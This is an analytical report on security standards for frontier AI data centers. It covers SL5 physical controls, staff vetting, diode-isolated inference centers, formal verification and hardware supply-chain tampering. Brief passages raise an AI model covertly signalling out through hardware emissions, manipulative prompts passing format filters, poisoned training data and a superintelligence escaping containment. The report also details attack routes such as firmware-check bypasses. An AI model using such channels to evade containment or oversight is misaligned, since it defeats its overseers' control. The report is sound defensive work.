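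Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, including where pipes, ducts and power cables pass through, and must muffle sound enough to prevent eavesdropping. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must not open and must block radio and optical signals. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect a second person following the first. Fences and guarded areas outside the zone give staff more chances to notice an intruder, so Thiergart and colleagues want companies to consider them when choosing a site.

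Sensors must cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Under the SCIF rules, guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is lying open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A running server cluster can't be locked in a container, so the five-minute rule seems to fit better. A remote site would then need its own guards close by.

The draft also requires protection against emanations, following the government's TEMPEST rules. Radio shielding keeps signals from leaving the red zone, and power conditioning stops an attacker from learning about the computations by monitoring the power line. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment. Racks that run covered models need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their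 original power. Thiergart and colleagues include the extra layer because an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

Some rules are stricter than those for a government SCIF. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a red zone must run in hardened or alarmed conduit even when the traffic is encrypted, whereas ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

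The draft is more flexible in other respects. A company applies a subset of ICD 705, chosen according to whether it mainly fears the theft of weights and keys or also fears sabotage, theft of research ideas and models that act on their own. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated directive with additions for AI data centers. Until someone writes one, an outsider can learn little about a site's walls and alarms from a claim that it meets "the applicable subset".

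### Five levels of trust for staff

Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of model weights at SenL-5, and requirements increase with the level. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a background form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources a private employer may lawfully use.

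| Level | Vetting | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Background form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Accepting two-person approval; giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

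The company repeats the vetting every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and sooner if someone changes jobs or monitoring turns up a concern. At the lower levels, monitoring means periodic criminal record checks and account audits. At SenL-5, the company closely watches what custodians do on the systems they can access. An insider threat team of security, legal and human resources staff can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

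Two authorized people must be present in a red zone at all times. A SenL-5 holder must stay beside anyone without SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff and repair technicians, throughout the visit, and the company logs what the visitor does.

The rule that only staff with SenL-5, the highest level, may enter red zones unescorted is hard to reconcile with the network design. All workstations on the SL5 Network are in red zones, so every researcher who uses one must either hold that level or work under escort. A company with 400 researchers and 20 weight custodians would have to escort 380 people every day, or promote most of them to a level meant for a small group. The task force rewrote the vetting control in June, and SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* now refers only to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which would be much easier to manage. But the edition's *Security Architecture Overview*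 still requires SenL-5 for unescorted entry to any red zone. A company can't work out how many people to vet until the task force settles which rule applies.

### Government checks on company staff

In March, Thiergart and colleagues called their staff levels the closest a private system could feasibly come to a government clearance, but doubted that they would suffice against top-priority state operations. The June text goes further and lets a company either use the private system or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates its staff and decides whom to clear. The SL5 Task Force considers the partnership stronger, but it may require a new law.

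Gekker and colleagues make a fuller proposal for government background checks. Most technology companies check a candidate's criminal record and past jobs. Government investigators also look into finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. They take fingerprints and may use a polygraph. Applicants who lie to them can face legal penalties. The government could give full clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, or it could use only parts of the process, such as checks for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

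To show the need, Gekker and colleagues point to North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. They also cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Better identity checks might well have caught the North Koreans. The engineer's case is less clear, because a person with a clean record can change loyalties after being hired. Repeated vetting only partly addresses that problem. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk, and foreign agents are especially hard to catch. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not place them among the ten most important measures.

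Many of these people are not American. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that companies could not replace these people and that the government's clearance process was too slow for the industry. A crude rule can also do great damage. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign staff, until the department withdrew the requirement over two weeks later.

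Just Security proposes screening people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality. For most employees, the screening would cover only immigration status and government watch lists. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would answer questions about travel to certain countries and business ties there. The few who could move raw model weights would face the closest scrutiny.

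State law also restricts how private employers check candidates. If a California company hires an outside firm for an investigative report on a candidate, it must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy. An expert on economic espionage told the US Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. If the government ran the checks, it could withhold the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation.

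As a first step, the White House used *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to tell defense, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies by early October 2026, and listed help with vetting staff as one possible form of support. The memorandum does not require companies to accept. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes a proposal in the annual defense bill that relies less on screening and would make the government's AI contractors report potential insider threats.

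### What the draft leaves open

Besides private vetting, Thiergart and colleagues single out two problems they cannot yet solve. One is how to reliably detect hostile content in outside data, such as training documents that an attacker has written to corrupt a model. Their draft requires companies to isolate and screen outside data. They admit that the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers, so they also require companies to invest in research. An assessor can confirm that a company spent the money, but this doesn't show whether the next batch of data is safe.

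They are also unsure whether encryption can secure long-distance links against the strongest states. If it cannot, companies may have to give up training one model across several sites, or find a very different way to do it. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might exchange model updates once a day on physical disks.

The longer list of questions at the back of the draft may be a bigger problem for builders. In June, the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still listed how strong the rack shielding should be, which TEMPEST zone red zones belong to, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. An architect needs these answers before drawing the first floor plan. The draft makes a good case for deciding early, but it does not yet settle these points. The task force should do so before it adds controls that companies could adopt later.

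### Whether anyone could tell that a site had reached SL5

A government official accredits a SCIF in the intelligence community, but under the SL5 draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does so. That person works for the managers who pay for the building and lose money if it opens late. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Until that is answered, a customer or government should treat "SL5-accredited" as the company's claim about itself.

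An outside accreditor would have trouble too, because SL5 means only that a system could "plausibly thwart" its attackers, and no ordinary test reproduces a state's top-priority operation. An assessor can measure the shielding on a rack and time the guards, but this shows only that the site meets the draft, not that the draft is good enough.

The best answer so far is Nevo's proposal that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter in "live-fire" exercises. They would use secret software flaws, break-ins, deception of staff and borrowed insider credentials. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. A successful attack would prove that a defense had failed, but an unsuccessful one would prove much less, because an exercise that lasts weeks cannot imitate an enemy who recruits a technician and waits three years. Even so, a buyer would learn more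 from regular attacks by professionals than from a certificate signed by the company's own officer.

Thiergart makes a more modest claim in her talk. She thinks nothing can contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong security buys time and makes attacks much more expensive for foreign states. On that view, a site can be worth building even if nobody can prove it meets SL5.

### What the rules would cost researchers

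Nobody has published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow research down. Staff would work in windowless rooms without phones or a direct internet connection, and wait for approvals that staff elsewhere would not need. Thiergart herself said in 2025 that the strict compartments typical of secret government programs would reduce productivity too much to be practical, and that engineers would not move to the desert to live beside their servers. The task force now plans to benchmark productivity behind an air gap and build a prototype data center with AI companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page that recruits researchers for the project and gives no results yet.

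These results matter because competition is part of the case for government help. If SL5 reduced researchers' output by five percent, a company might accept it as soon as its models became dangerous. If the reduction were 50 percent, the company would delay as long as it could, and a six-month switch would not happen in practice.

The task force replies that companies can prepare now and bear most of the daily inconvenience later. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an online post, suggests laying extra network cables without using them, or recording, with consent, which websites staff rely on, so that the company knows what an air gap would take away. Both are cheap and useful. But a company that wants to change over in six months needs finished red zones, chips with the right features and a large group of vetted staff by then. It has to pay for all of these in advance, even though it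 may never change over.

The daily restrictions also protect weights better than they protect research ideas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn can leak in conversation. Soundproof walls don't prevent a researcher from discussing those ideas elsewhere.

### Starting from losses instead of controls

Comer and Young start from the losses an owner cannot accept and arrive at a more radical design. In a March 2026 presentation hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they report that adding controls to a general-purpose data center, which is much of what an overlay does, has "limited upside."

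They began by writing down the steps that an AI data center has to perform and sketching a generic layout. Then they cut every step and feature they could do without, decided how the remaining parts must behave, and repeated the process. It led them to five choices:

- The center tolerates delays and need not be available all the time.
- It runs fixed software and has no networking.
- Its equipment is custom-built for one purpose.
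- Only a restricted set of physical items may come in.
- Very few people work on site.

A center like this needs fewer rules because it gives an attacker less to exploit. A company would have far fewer people to vet and escort because hardly anyone would be on site, and it would not need to test and sign a stream of new programs because the software would be fixed. Comer and Young compare the site to a factory that turns set materials into a set product.

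The evidence for their method is thin. They report that executives agreed on a strategy in two days instead of two months and that the process settled some security debates, but they do not report anyone attacking a site designed this way. They also admit the work depends on subject experts and a skilled facilitator, so another team might make different choices.

The SL5 draft differs partly because it has a different purpose. Thiergart also said in 2025 that SL5 would require radically simpler systems, and the draft allows only the minimum of software in an enclave. But the task force wants to protect a working research company, where hundreds of people change code every day, and fixed software would stop much of that work. The five choices are far better suited to a data center that only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed building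 sites specifically for that job, and RAND believes operators can build them today with proven technology.

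## The case for separate facilities built for security

Supporters of separate facilities doubt that anyone can soon make a general research data center safe against the strongest states. Researchers there keep changing the code, bring in outside data and move weights among thousands of machines, and each of these activities gives attackers an opportunity. A center used only for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, doesn't need most of these activities. RAND calls such a site a secure inference data center and intends it to meet SL5.

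Leading companies are far from that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic called state attackers who use chains of unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer could meet that standard. This evidence does not show that the companies could never reach the higher level.

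In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5. It has since changed its view, probably largely because these sites have a narrower purpose.

### The path of one request

RAND's design divides the center into separate areas, or realms, so that a break-in to one does not open the next. It uses data diodes, which physically restrict data to flowing in one direction. The rules for what may cross between realms are formally verified protocols, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that the protocols work as intended.

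A common type of data diode is a fiber-optic cable with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. The receiving end cannot emit light, so no software fault or stolen password can reverse the flow. The sender also gets no confirmation that a message arrived. Ordinary internet connections depend on such confirmations and do not work across a diode, so operators send data more than once or add extra information that lets the receiver repair errors.

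Suppose a disaster agency asks a model in such a center to compare evacuation plans for a flooded valley. In a simple arrangement of RAND's three elements, the request would first reach an entry machine that holds no model weights. This machine would reject requests from senders without credentials, remove everything except plain text so that an infected attachment could not get through, and enforce a maximum length.

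The text would then cross an incoming diode. A hacker who took over the entry machine could send data inward but would receive nothing back, so he could not explore the inner network or pull files out through the diode. Behind the diode, a small program would reject any message that did not fit the format exactly, which would block many attempts to exploit bugs in the machines beyond it. Correctly formatted text meant to trick the model would still get through, because the program would check only the format.

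The model would run in the innermost realm, on accelerators that load the weights from local storage. The software there would be fixed, making it much harder for an intruder to add tools. This realm could send only blocks of text, and only to an exit gate. There, a second small program would check the answer's format and length, and hardware would limit how many bits could leave per second. The answer would then cross an outgoing diode to a machine that delivers it to the agency, and nobody could send commands in by this route. Militaries already use similar gates, called cross-domain solutions, to move data between networks with different levels of secrecy.

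The rate limit keeps the weights inside because they are so large. The outgoing diode does not, because it will carry any data outward. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on verifying AI treaties, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which would take more than three years to leave at 5 kilobits per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 50 years, but the link could still carry roughly nine million words of answers a day.

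A slow link does little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key could be sent out over it in about a twentieth of a second, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights might need nothing else. A short description of an algorithm, or one sensitive request, would not take much longer. RAND wants to protect algorithms and users' data as well as weights, so the programs at each crossing must never pass on the wrong data.

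### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. For example, engineers might prove that the exit gate only sends text from the approved answer and never sends more than the permitted length. The proof covers every message anyone could send, whereas testing covers only the messages that engineers try. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

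Proofs are practical only for small programs, because they have to account for every state a program can reach, and each new feature can interact with all the others. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and its proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of code. RAND therefore keeps features to a minimum and reserves formal methods for the components that need the most assurance.

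Until recently, formally verifying even a small kernel took years. The verification of seL4, a kernel for high-security uses, required 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem had the model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

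EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points for test programs and show that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes in a modeled computing environment. The seL4 team proved a much stronger result, that a whole kernel does what its specification requires. A gate that never crashes could still send out an encryption key. Claude's kind of proof would be most useful on the entry side, because attackers often use memory errors to take over programs that read their input.

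The xv6 project is more like seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days, including the time to develop their method, and used AI agents to help write the proofs. They found 11 bugs in the kernel, which had not been designed for verification. People still did much of the planning, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. Zeldovich also co-wrote the Anthropic post, but this overlap matters less than usual because software checked the proofs.

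However, Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not yet proved that one process cannot leak data to another, which is close to what a secure inference center needs most. Their result shows that proofs about kernels take much less effort with AI, but not how much effort a proof of secrecy would take.

A proof also depends on an accurate description of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the processor model they had taken from the organization that maintains the RISC-V chip standard. A tampered-with chip may not behave like the model, and a proof about software would not reveal the difference. These proofs do not cover AI accelerators or their firmware either, so a designer would need to place verified gates between the accelerators and the outside world.

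### What an assessor could check

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification ninth in importance among AI security measures, just behind a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights. Formal verification is also useful in a specification because an assessor can check it more objectively than a requirement for "increased" guarding. A control might require a machine-checked proof that the exit gate sends only approved answers, at no more than a stated rate.

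An assessor would rerun the proof checker and confirm that the program in the gate is identical to the one the engineers verified. The assessor would also have to read the statement they proved, because a flawless proof of a weak statement gives little assurance. Reading the statement takes the most skill, so the control should name the component, the exact property and the hardware that the proof assumes. RAND's report is an engineering strategy, so someone would still have to turn it into controls like this one.

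### Weights that come from somewhere else

A secure inference center does not train models, so its weights must come from another data center, which is probably easier to steal from. A spy who copies the weights there has no reason to attack the secure site. The developer would therefore have to guard the training run, encrypt the finished weights before transferring them, and destroy or secure every other copy, including training checkpoints. If the developer also serves the same model from ordinary data centers, the secure site adds little protection against theft.

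A separate secure site could be worth building even if a rival has stolen the model's weights. An intelligence agency also needs to keep its questions secret and to know that nobody has altered the model that answers them. The site can help with both, provided the model was sound when it arrived. It would not protect the developer's research know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think could require isolated facilities of its own.

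RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule out many uses, so it recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Users would probably have to give up live web searches, and an operator could not install a new model as readily as a cloud company does.

Emergency response is the least obvious choice. Comer and Young, one of whom works at RAND, designed a center under very similar constraints and also accepted delays and interruptions. Such a center could help an agency plan for floods, but it would be a poor choice during a flood, when rescuers need answers within minutes.

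Throughput depends on how much risk the operator accepts. Nine million words a day would give 3,000 analysts 3,000 words each, but would not support a public chatbot or large teams of AI agents writing code. If the operator made the link 100 times faster, an attacker could send out a terabyte of weights in about six months instead of 50 years. The operator would then have to rely more on the exit gate and on detecting an intruder in time.

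Custom equipment and proofs would give the first site a high cost per answer, because much of the engineering costs the same for a small site as for a large one. But the first site doesn't need to be large. Ten accelerators with 100 gigabytes of memory each could hold a terabyte of weights, though the operator would need more memory for the computation. Later sites could reuse the design and many of the proofs.

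### Today or 2028

RAND's "today" and the later target that Thiergart and colleagues set for SL5 differ largely because the two plans differ in scope.

| | Secure inference data center | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside | Running finished models | Training, research and internal use of models |
| Software | Fixed | Changes often; staff test and sign code before it enters a weight enclave |
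| Outside connections | Limited | None |
| Readiness | Possible with proven technology, after detailed design and prototypes | 2028 or 2029, with a switch within six months |
| Form | Engineering strategy | Controls for an assessor, still incomplete |

"Today" refers only to the state of the technology. RAND's next steps are detailed design and prototyping, and a builder would then have to finish the proofs, order equipment and construct a guarded building. A first site could easily take until 2028 as well.

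Gekker and colleagues, who include RAND researchers, are more cautious. They estimate that SL5 will take at least five years, and they expect hardware that resists tampering by states to be 18 months to four years away. Both views can be right if a small site can rely on walls and guards until better hardware arrives, and if a whole research company takes longer to change than one building. Having skilled testers attack a prototype would provide better evidence than either estimate.

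A government that wants protected AI for its own analysts has good reason to begin with a small site, because it can build one without waiting for companies to reorganize their research. A developer that fears losing a model during training would gain little from such a site and needs the broader protections in the SL5 draft.

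## Whether hardware tampering can be prevented or detected

Every secure site uses machines made by other companies. Buyers can usually detect counterfeit parts and altered firmware, but it is much harder to detect a state's changes to a few chips bound for one customer. A change made in the chip factory may go undetected in every later check. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing can "bypass all other security mechanisms."

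### What specifications require of suppliers

The main specification for buying hardware is NIST's SP 800-161, a guide to supply chain security revised in 2022. It explains how to apply controls from SP 800-53 to suppliers and adds some new ones. One of these, SR-13, requires a company to list its direct suppliers, what each provides, which systems use it and how critical it is.

A tampered part may come from much further down the supply chain, because a server maker buys boards from one company, which buys chips from another. The SL5 draft therefore asks the company to keep an inventory of all suppliers and to look into fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. It also requires contractors to pass their security requirements on to subcontractors. The draft assigns suppliers' developers to the same five sensitivity levels it uses for the company's own staff, but a chipmaker with thousands of engineers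 and many customers may well refuse to let one customer vet those engineers.

Thiergart and colleagues leave most of the detail to NIST. Of the nine supply chain controls in their March text, six call for the company to apply SP 800-161, and the text does not fill in several details that NIST leaves blank. The inspection control suggests X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterward, but does not specify which parts to inspect or how often. Another control calls for companies to test "a sample" of accelerators but does not give the sample size. The March text calls for checks on component origins but has no separate control for provenance records, which show where a part came from and who handled it.

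### From the chip design to the repair bench

The chip industry has no standard way to divide its supply chain into stages, so Matthew Areno, an Intel engineer, uses seven of his own, according to *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025). Intel's own teams analyzed threats so differently that they had trouble exchanging information. For military equipment, *Supply Chain Attack Framework and Attack Patterns* (Miller, 2013) catalogs 41 ways to insert malicious hardware, software, firmware or data, both at suppliers' sites and in transit between them.

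**Design.** A modern chip contains blocks of circuitry from several companies, and engineers assemble them with commercial design software. An attacker could add a circuit that does nothing until it receives a certain input, or alter the design software so that it inserts the circuit. Either attack requires an insider at one of these companies or a deep intrusion into its network. The main controls are vetting developers and having several people review each change. If a company cannot trust any supplier of a critical part, the SL5 draft tells it to develop the part itself and keep the source code and build scripts.

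Someone with access to a chip factory's production files could add or change transistors after the designers have finished. The buyer's best way to detect this is to take finished chips apart and compare them with the design. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tried this on four generations of chips and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. All three misses were on the newest generation, which used a 28-nanometer process. AI accelerators use much finer processes, and Nvidia's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so the method looks more promising for simpler chips. The US government's Trusted Foundry program vets factories, but private companies can use it only for work on government contracts.

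During assembly, a worker or subcontractor could add a chip to a server board, replace the memory that stores its firmware, or install a counterfeit part. The buyer can compare X-ray images of the board with those of a known good one. The manufacturer can also sign a list of each server's parts and serial numbers for the buyer to check on delivery. Intel runs a program that gives customers this kind of data. The list reveals a swapped part but not an extra one that has no serial number.

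An attacker who controls the factory's programming station, or steals the key that signs updates, can put malicious firmware on thousands of machines. Signed firmware is the control. The manufacturer signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before running the code. NIST's SP 800-193 also recommends that devices detect corrupted firmware and recover from it. But a signature only shows that the signer had the private key. In 2024 the security firm Binarly found that hundreds of computer models trusted a test key labeled "DO NOT TRUST", whose private half had leaked. A specification therefore has to cover how suppliers store their keys as well as whether they sign firmware.

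**Shipping.** Anyone with access to a warehouse, truck or customs office may be able to open a box and reseal it. Numbered seals and tracked, guarded transport make this harder, although a state can probably forge a seal. Miller's list of countermeasures includes hiding the buyer's identity, so that an attacker can't tell which box to open. Anonymity works better for spare parts than for an order of 100,000 accelerators, which few companies could have placed.

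During installation, a contractor could plug in an extra device, leave a default password on a management controller, or install old firmware with known flaws. Escorting contractors and requiring two people to be present reduce these risks. The company can also reload all firmware from copies it has checked, and refuse to connect any machine that fails attestation, a check of the machine's signed report on its identity and software. These two measures undo most firmware tampering from earlier stages, unless the attacker has changed the hardware that does the checking.

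Replacements for failed parts keep arriving long after the first inspection. An attacker who compromises a repair depot or just one technician can get a tampered part inside. Miller's countermeasures also include buying many of the spares with the original order and keeping them under guard. A company should check later replacements as carefully as new machines, and destroy failed parts that held model weights instead of returning them.

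Buying from a second supplier is useful, but its effect on security depends on how the company combines the two suppliers' equipment. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of compromising each supplier. If data must pass through an encryption device from each, the attacker has to compromise both to read it, and the chance falls to 1 percent. If the company instead splits its servers between the two suppliers, and one compromised server is enough for the attack to succeed, the chance rises to 19 percent. The SL5 draft requires the first arrangement on links between sites. A second supplier of accelerators mainly protects against shortages.

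### Cables, cooling and power

IAPS points out that attackers can also tamper with cables, cooling and power systems before installation. The ends of a fast optical cable contain small chips, and a modified cable could copy or corrupt the traffic. The SL5 draft requires encryption between accelerators in weight enclaves, which would make the copied data useless to a thief, but a saboteur could still make the cable fail at a bad moment.

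Cooling and power equipment handles no model weights, so the main danger is sabotage. An attacker who controls the pumps could stop them, forcing the accelerators to shut down to avoid overheating. One who controls the power supply might also damage hardware. A hidden radio in either system would let the attacker send the command from outside, even if the building's control network had no internet connection.

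Simple precautions work fairly well for power and cooling equipment. An operator can install temperature sensors and circuit breakers that do not depend on the supplier's software, keep manual controls, and search new equipment for radios. A pump is much easier to take apart than an accelerator. Replacing a suspect transformer is harder because new ones take a long time to arrive, which is a good reason to vet suppliers before ordering. Thiergart and colleagues give far more detail on protecting accelerators than on this equipment. IAPS wants governments to find out which data center components come from China and move those supply chains to more trusted places.

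### What a device's signed report shows

A root of trust lets a company check every machine without opening any of them. As the machine starts, each program computes the hash of the next one before running it. A protected register combines the hashes:

new register value = hash(old register value + hash of the next program)

Nobody can feasibly work backward from this value, so malicious code that starts later cannot reset the register to make the machine look clean. To check the machine, the company sends it a random number. The root of trust signs that number together with the register value, so an attacker cannot reuse an old report. The company then compares the register value with its list of approved values.

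Several industry specifications cover parts of this process. The Trusted Computing Group, a consortium, specifies both the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds the register and keys, and DICE, a scheme for smaller devices. DMTF, which writes standards for managing computers, publishes SPDM, a protocol that lets a server request a certificate and a signed record of firmware from an accelerator or network card. The Open Compute Project, in which data center companies share hardware designs, hosts Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their processors. Under the project's S.A.F.E. program, approved security firms review device firmware.

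| Specification | What a successful check shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| TPM and DICE | Which measured software the device started with | That the software is safe, or that the hardware is untouched |
| SPDM | That a component holds a key its maker certified, and which firmware it reports | That the circuits are sound, or that nobody added a part |
| Caliptra | The identity and startup code of a chip, with a root of trust whose design outsiders can study | That the factory followed the design, or that the rest of the chip is clean |
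| S.A.F.E. | That an approved firm reviewed a particular firmware version | That the firm found every flaw, or that the chip is genuine |

An extra chip with no identity and no SPDM support would not appear in any of these reports. A hidden circuit inside a genuine accelerator could leave every hash correct. The reports also depend on secret keys that are installed in the chip or generated on it. Thiergart and colleagues call a key embedded during manufacturing the accelerator's "unforgeable identity", but it is unforgeable only if nobody copied the key at the factory. Attackers who can probe a running chip are also a problem.

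Flaws in the checking code can also let altered firmware through. In 2025, Binarly showed ways around the firmware checks on some Supermicro management controllers, including one that bypassed the controller's root of trust. An assessor should therefore read the check's design and also test it. The SL5 draft includes a good example, in which the company confirms that sample accelerators reject unsigned code, produce valid attestation reports and keep the host computer out of protected memory.

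### Ten tampered chips among 100,000

Suppose a company receives 100,000 accelerators and a state has tampered with ten of them. The company takes apart a random 1 percent, or 1,000 chips. Each tampered chip has a 99 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 90 percent (0.99^10). The company has only about a 10 percent chance of finding any, even if its examiners detect every tampered chip they inspect. If they miss half, the chance drops to about 5 percent.

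A larger sample quickly becomes impractical. The company would have to destroy about 26,000 accelerators to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten that were tampered with.

Sampling works much better against counterfeiters than against spies, because a counterfeiter makes money by selling many fakes, while a spy needs only a few chips in the right place. If 1 percent of the chips in a shipment of 100,000 are fake, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Fakes also tend to share visible faults, such as wrong markings or signs of earlier use, whereas a spy can make each altered chip look normal.

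The SL5 draft's sample tests make sense for a similar reason. If memory isolation fails because of a design mistake, it should fail on every accelerator of that model, so testing a handful of chips is enough to find the failure. A hidden circuit that the attacker added to the design would also be in every chip, but it would be hard to recognize among billions of transistors.

Random selection can protect a small site as well. If the company needs only 1,000 accelerators for its weight enclave and draws them at random from the 100,000 after delivery, there is about a 90 percent chance that the enclave contains none of the ten bad chips. This costs almost nothing, but it works only if the attacker cannot influence the draw. It does not help a training cluster that uses the whole shipment. Protecting that cluster depends on checking every machine's firmware, serial numbers and behavior.

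### Proven tampering and unproven suspicions

States have tampered with equipment on its way to customers. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010 that describes staff intercepting servers and routers, installing implants and sending the equipment on. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco package. According to the document, one implant made contact months later and gave the agency a way into the network.

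A state can also be the supplier. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to foreign governments. In 2024, Israel detonated thousands of pagers it had sold to Hezbollah through front companies. According to Reuters, Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious. Ordinary vetting is weak against a supplier whose owner is hidden, and inspectors can easily miss something designed to pass their test.

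There is also firm evidence of attacks on management controllers. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found malware in the controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. It wiped disks and blocked firmware updates while falsely reporting that they had been installed. In June 2025, CISA added a flaw in AMI's widely used controller software to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. The flaw let attackers bypass the login and take over the controller. Anyone who handles a server before delivery could install similar code, though neither case shows tampering in the supply chain. A fake update could defeat a company that relies on reloading firmware at installation, so the company should read the firmware back through a separate connection.

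The evidence for the best-known report of an implanted chip is weak. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had put tiny chips on Supermicro server boards that reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by the story but did not produce a tampered board. TAME's *Working Groups Report* (2019), by a forum of chip specialists from industry, government and universities, calls the story "heavily disputed". An attack of this kind is technically possible, but a specification can't rely on this story as proof that one has happened.

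Government findings on foreign-made components often show less than the headlines suggest. In 2012, a US Senate committee counted about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the military supply chain, which is strong evidence of fraud but not of sabotage. In 2019, Britain's oversight board for Huawei reported serious engineering defects, but Britain's cybersecurity agency did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. In 2024, US congressional investigators reported that Chinese-made port cranes contained cellular modems the ports had not ordered, but did not show that anyone had used the modems for spying or sabotage. In 2025, Reuters reported undocumented radios in Chinese-made solar power equipment, relying on unnamed sources. An unexplained radio is a good reason to remove a device, even without proof of its purpose.

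None of these cases involves an AI accelerator, but that is only mildly reassuring because, as RAND's experts warned, such operations seldom become public. In the proven cases, attackers opened boxes, set up front companies and exploited firmware, all of which are easier than hiding a circuit in an advanced chip. TAME also noted that industry may consider hidden circuits a relatively low risk. A first specification should therefore prioritize firmware, transport and supplier ownership.

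### Old firmware signatures and new attacks on cryptography

Signed firmware is only as secure as its signature method. One common method, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results on RSA with 1,024-bit keys. NIST has long ruled out such keys for new signatures but still lets systems use them to verify old signatures.

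The first result reduces the computation needed to forge a signature without learning the private key. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that two AI agents cut it from 1,380 core-years to 391, where a core-year is one processor core working for a year. But the attacker must also get the signing system to answer about 4 billion requests on data he chooses, which would take 46 days at 1,000 signatures a second. Firmware suppliers sign far fewer files than that, so they should notice the extra requests. The attack does not work if the signing device computes the hash itself. An intruder with this much access could also have the system sign his malicious firmware directly, without forging a signature.

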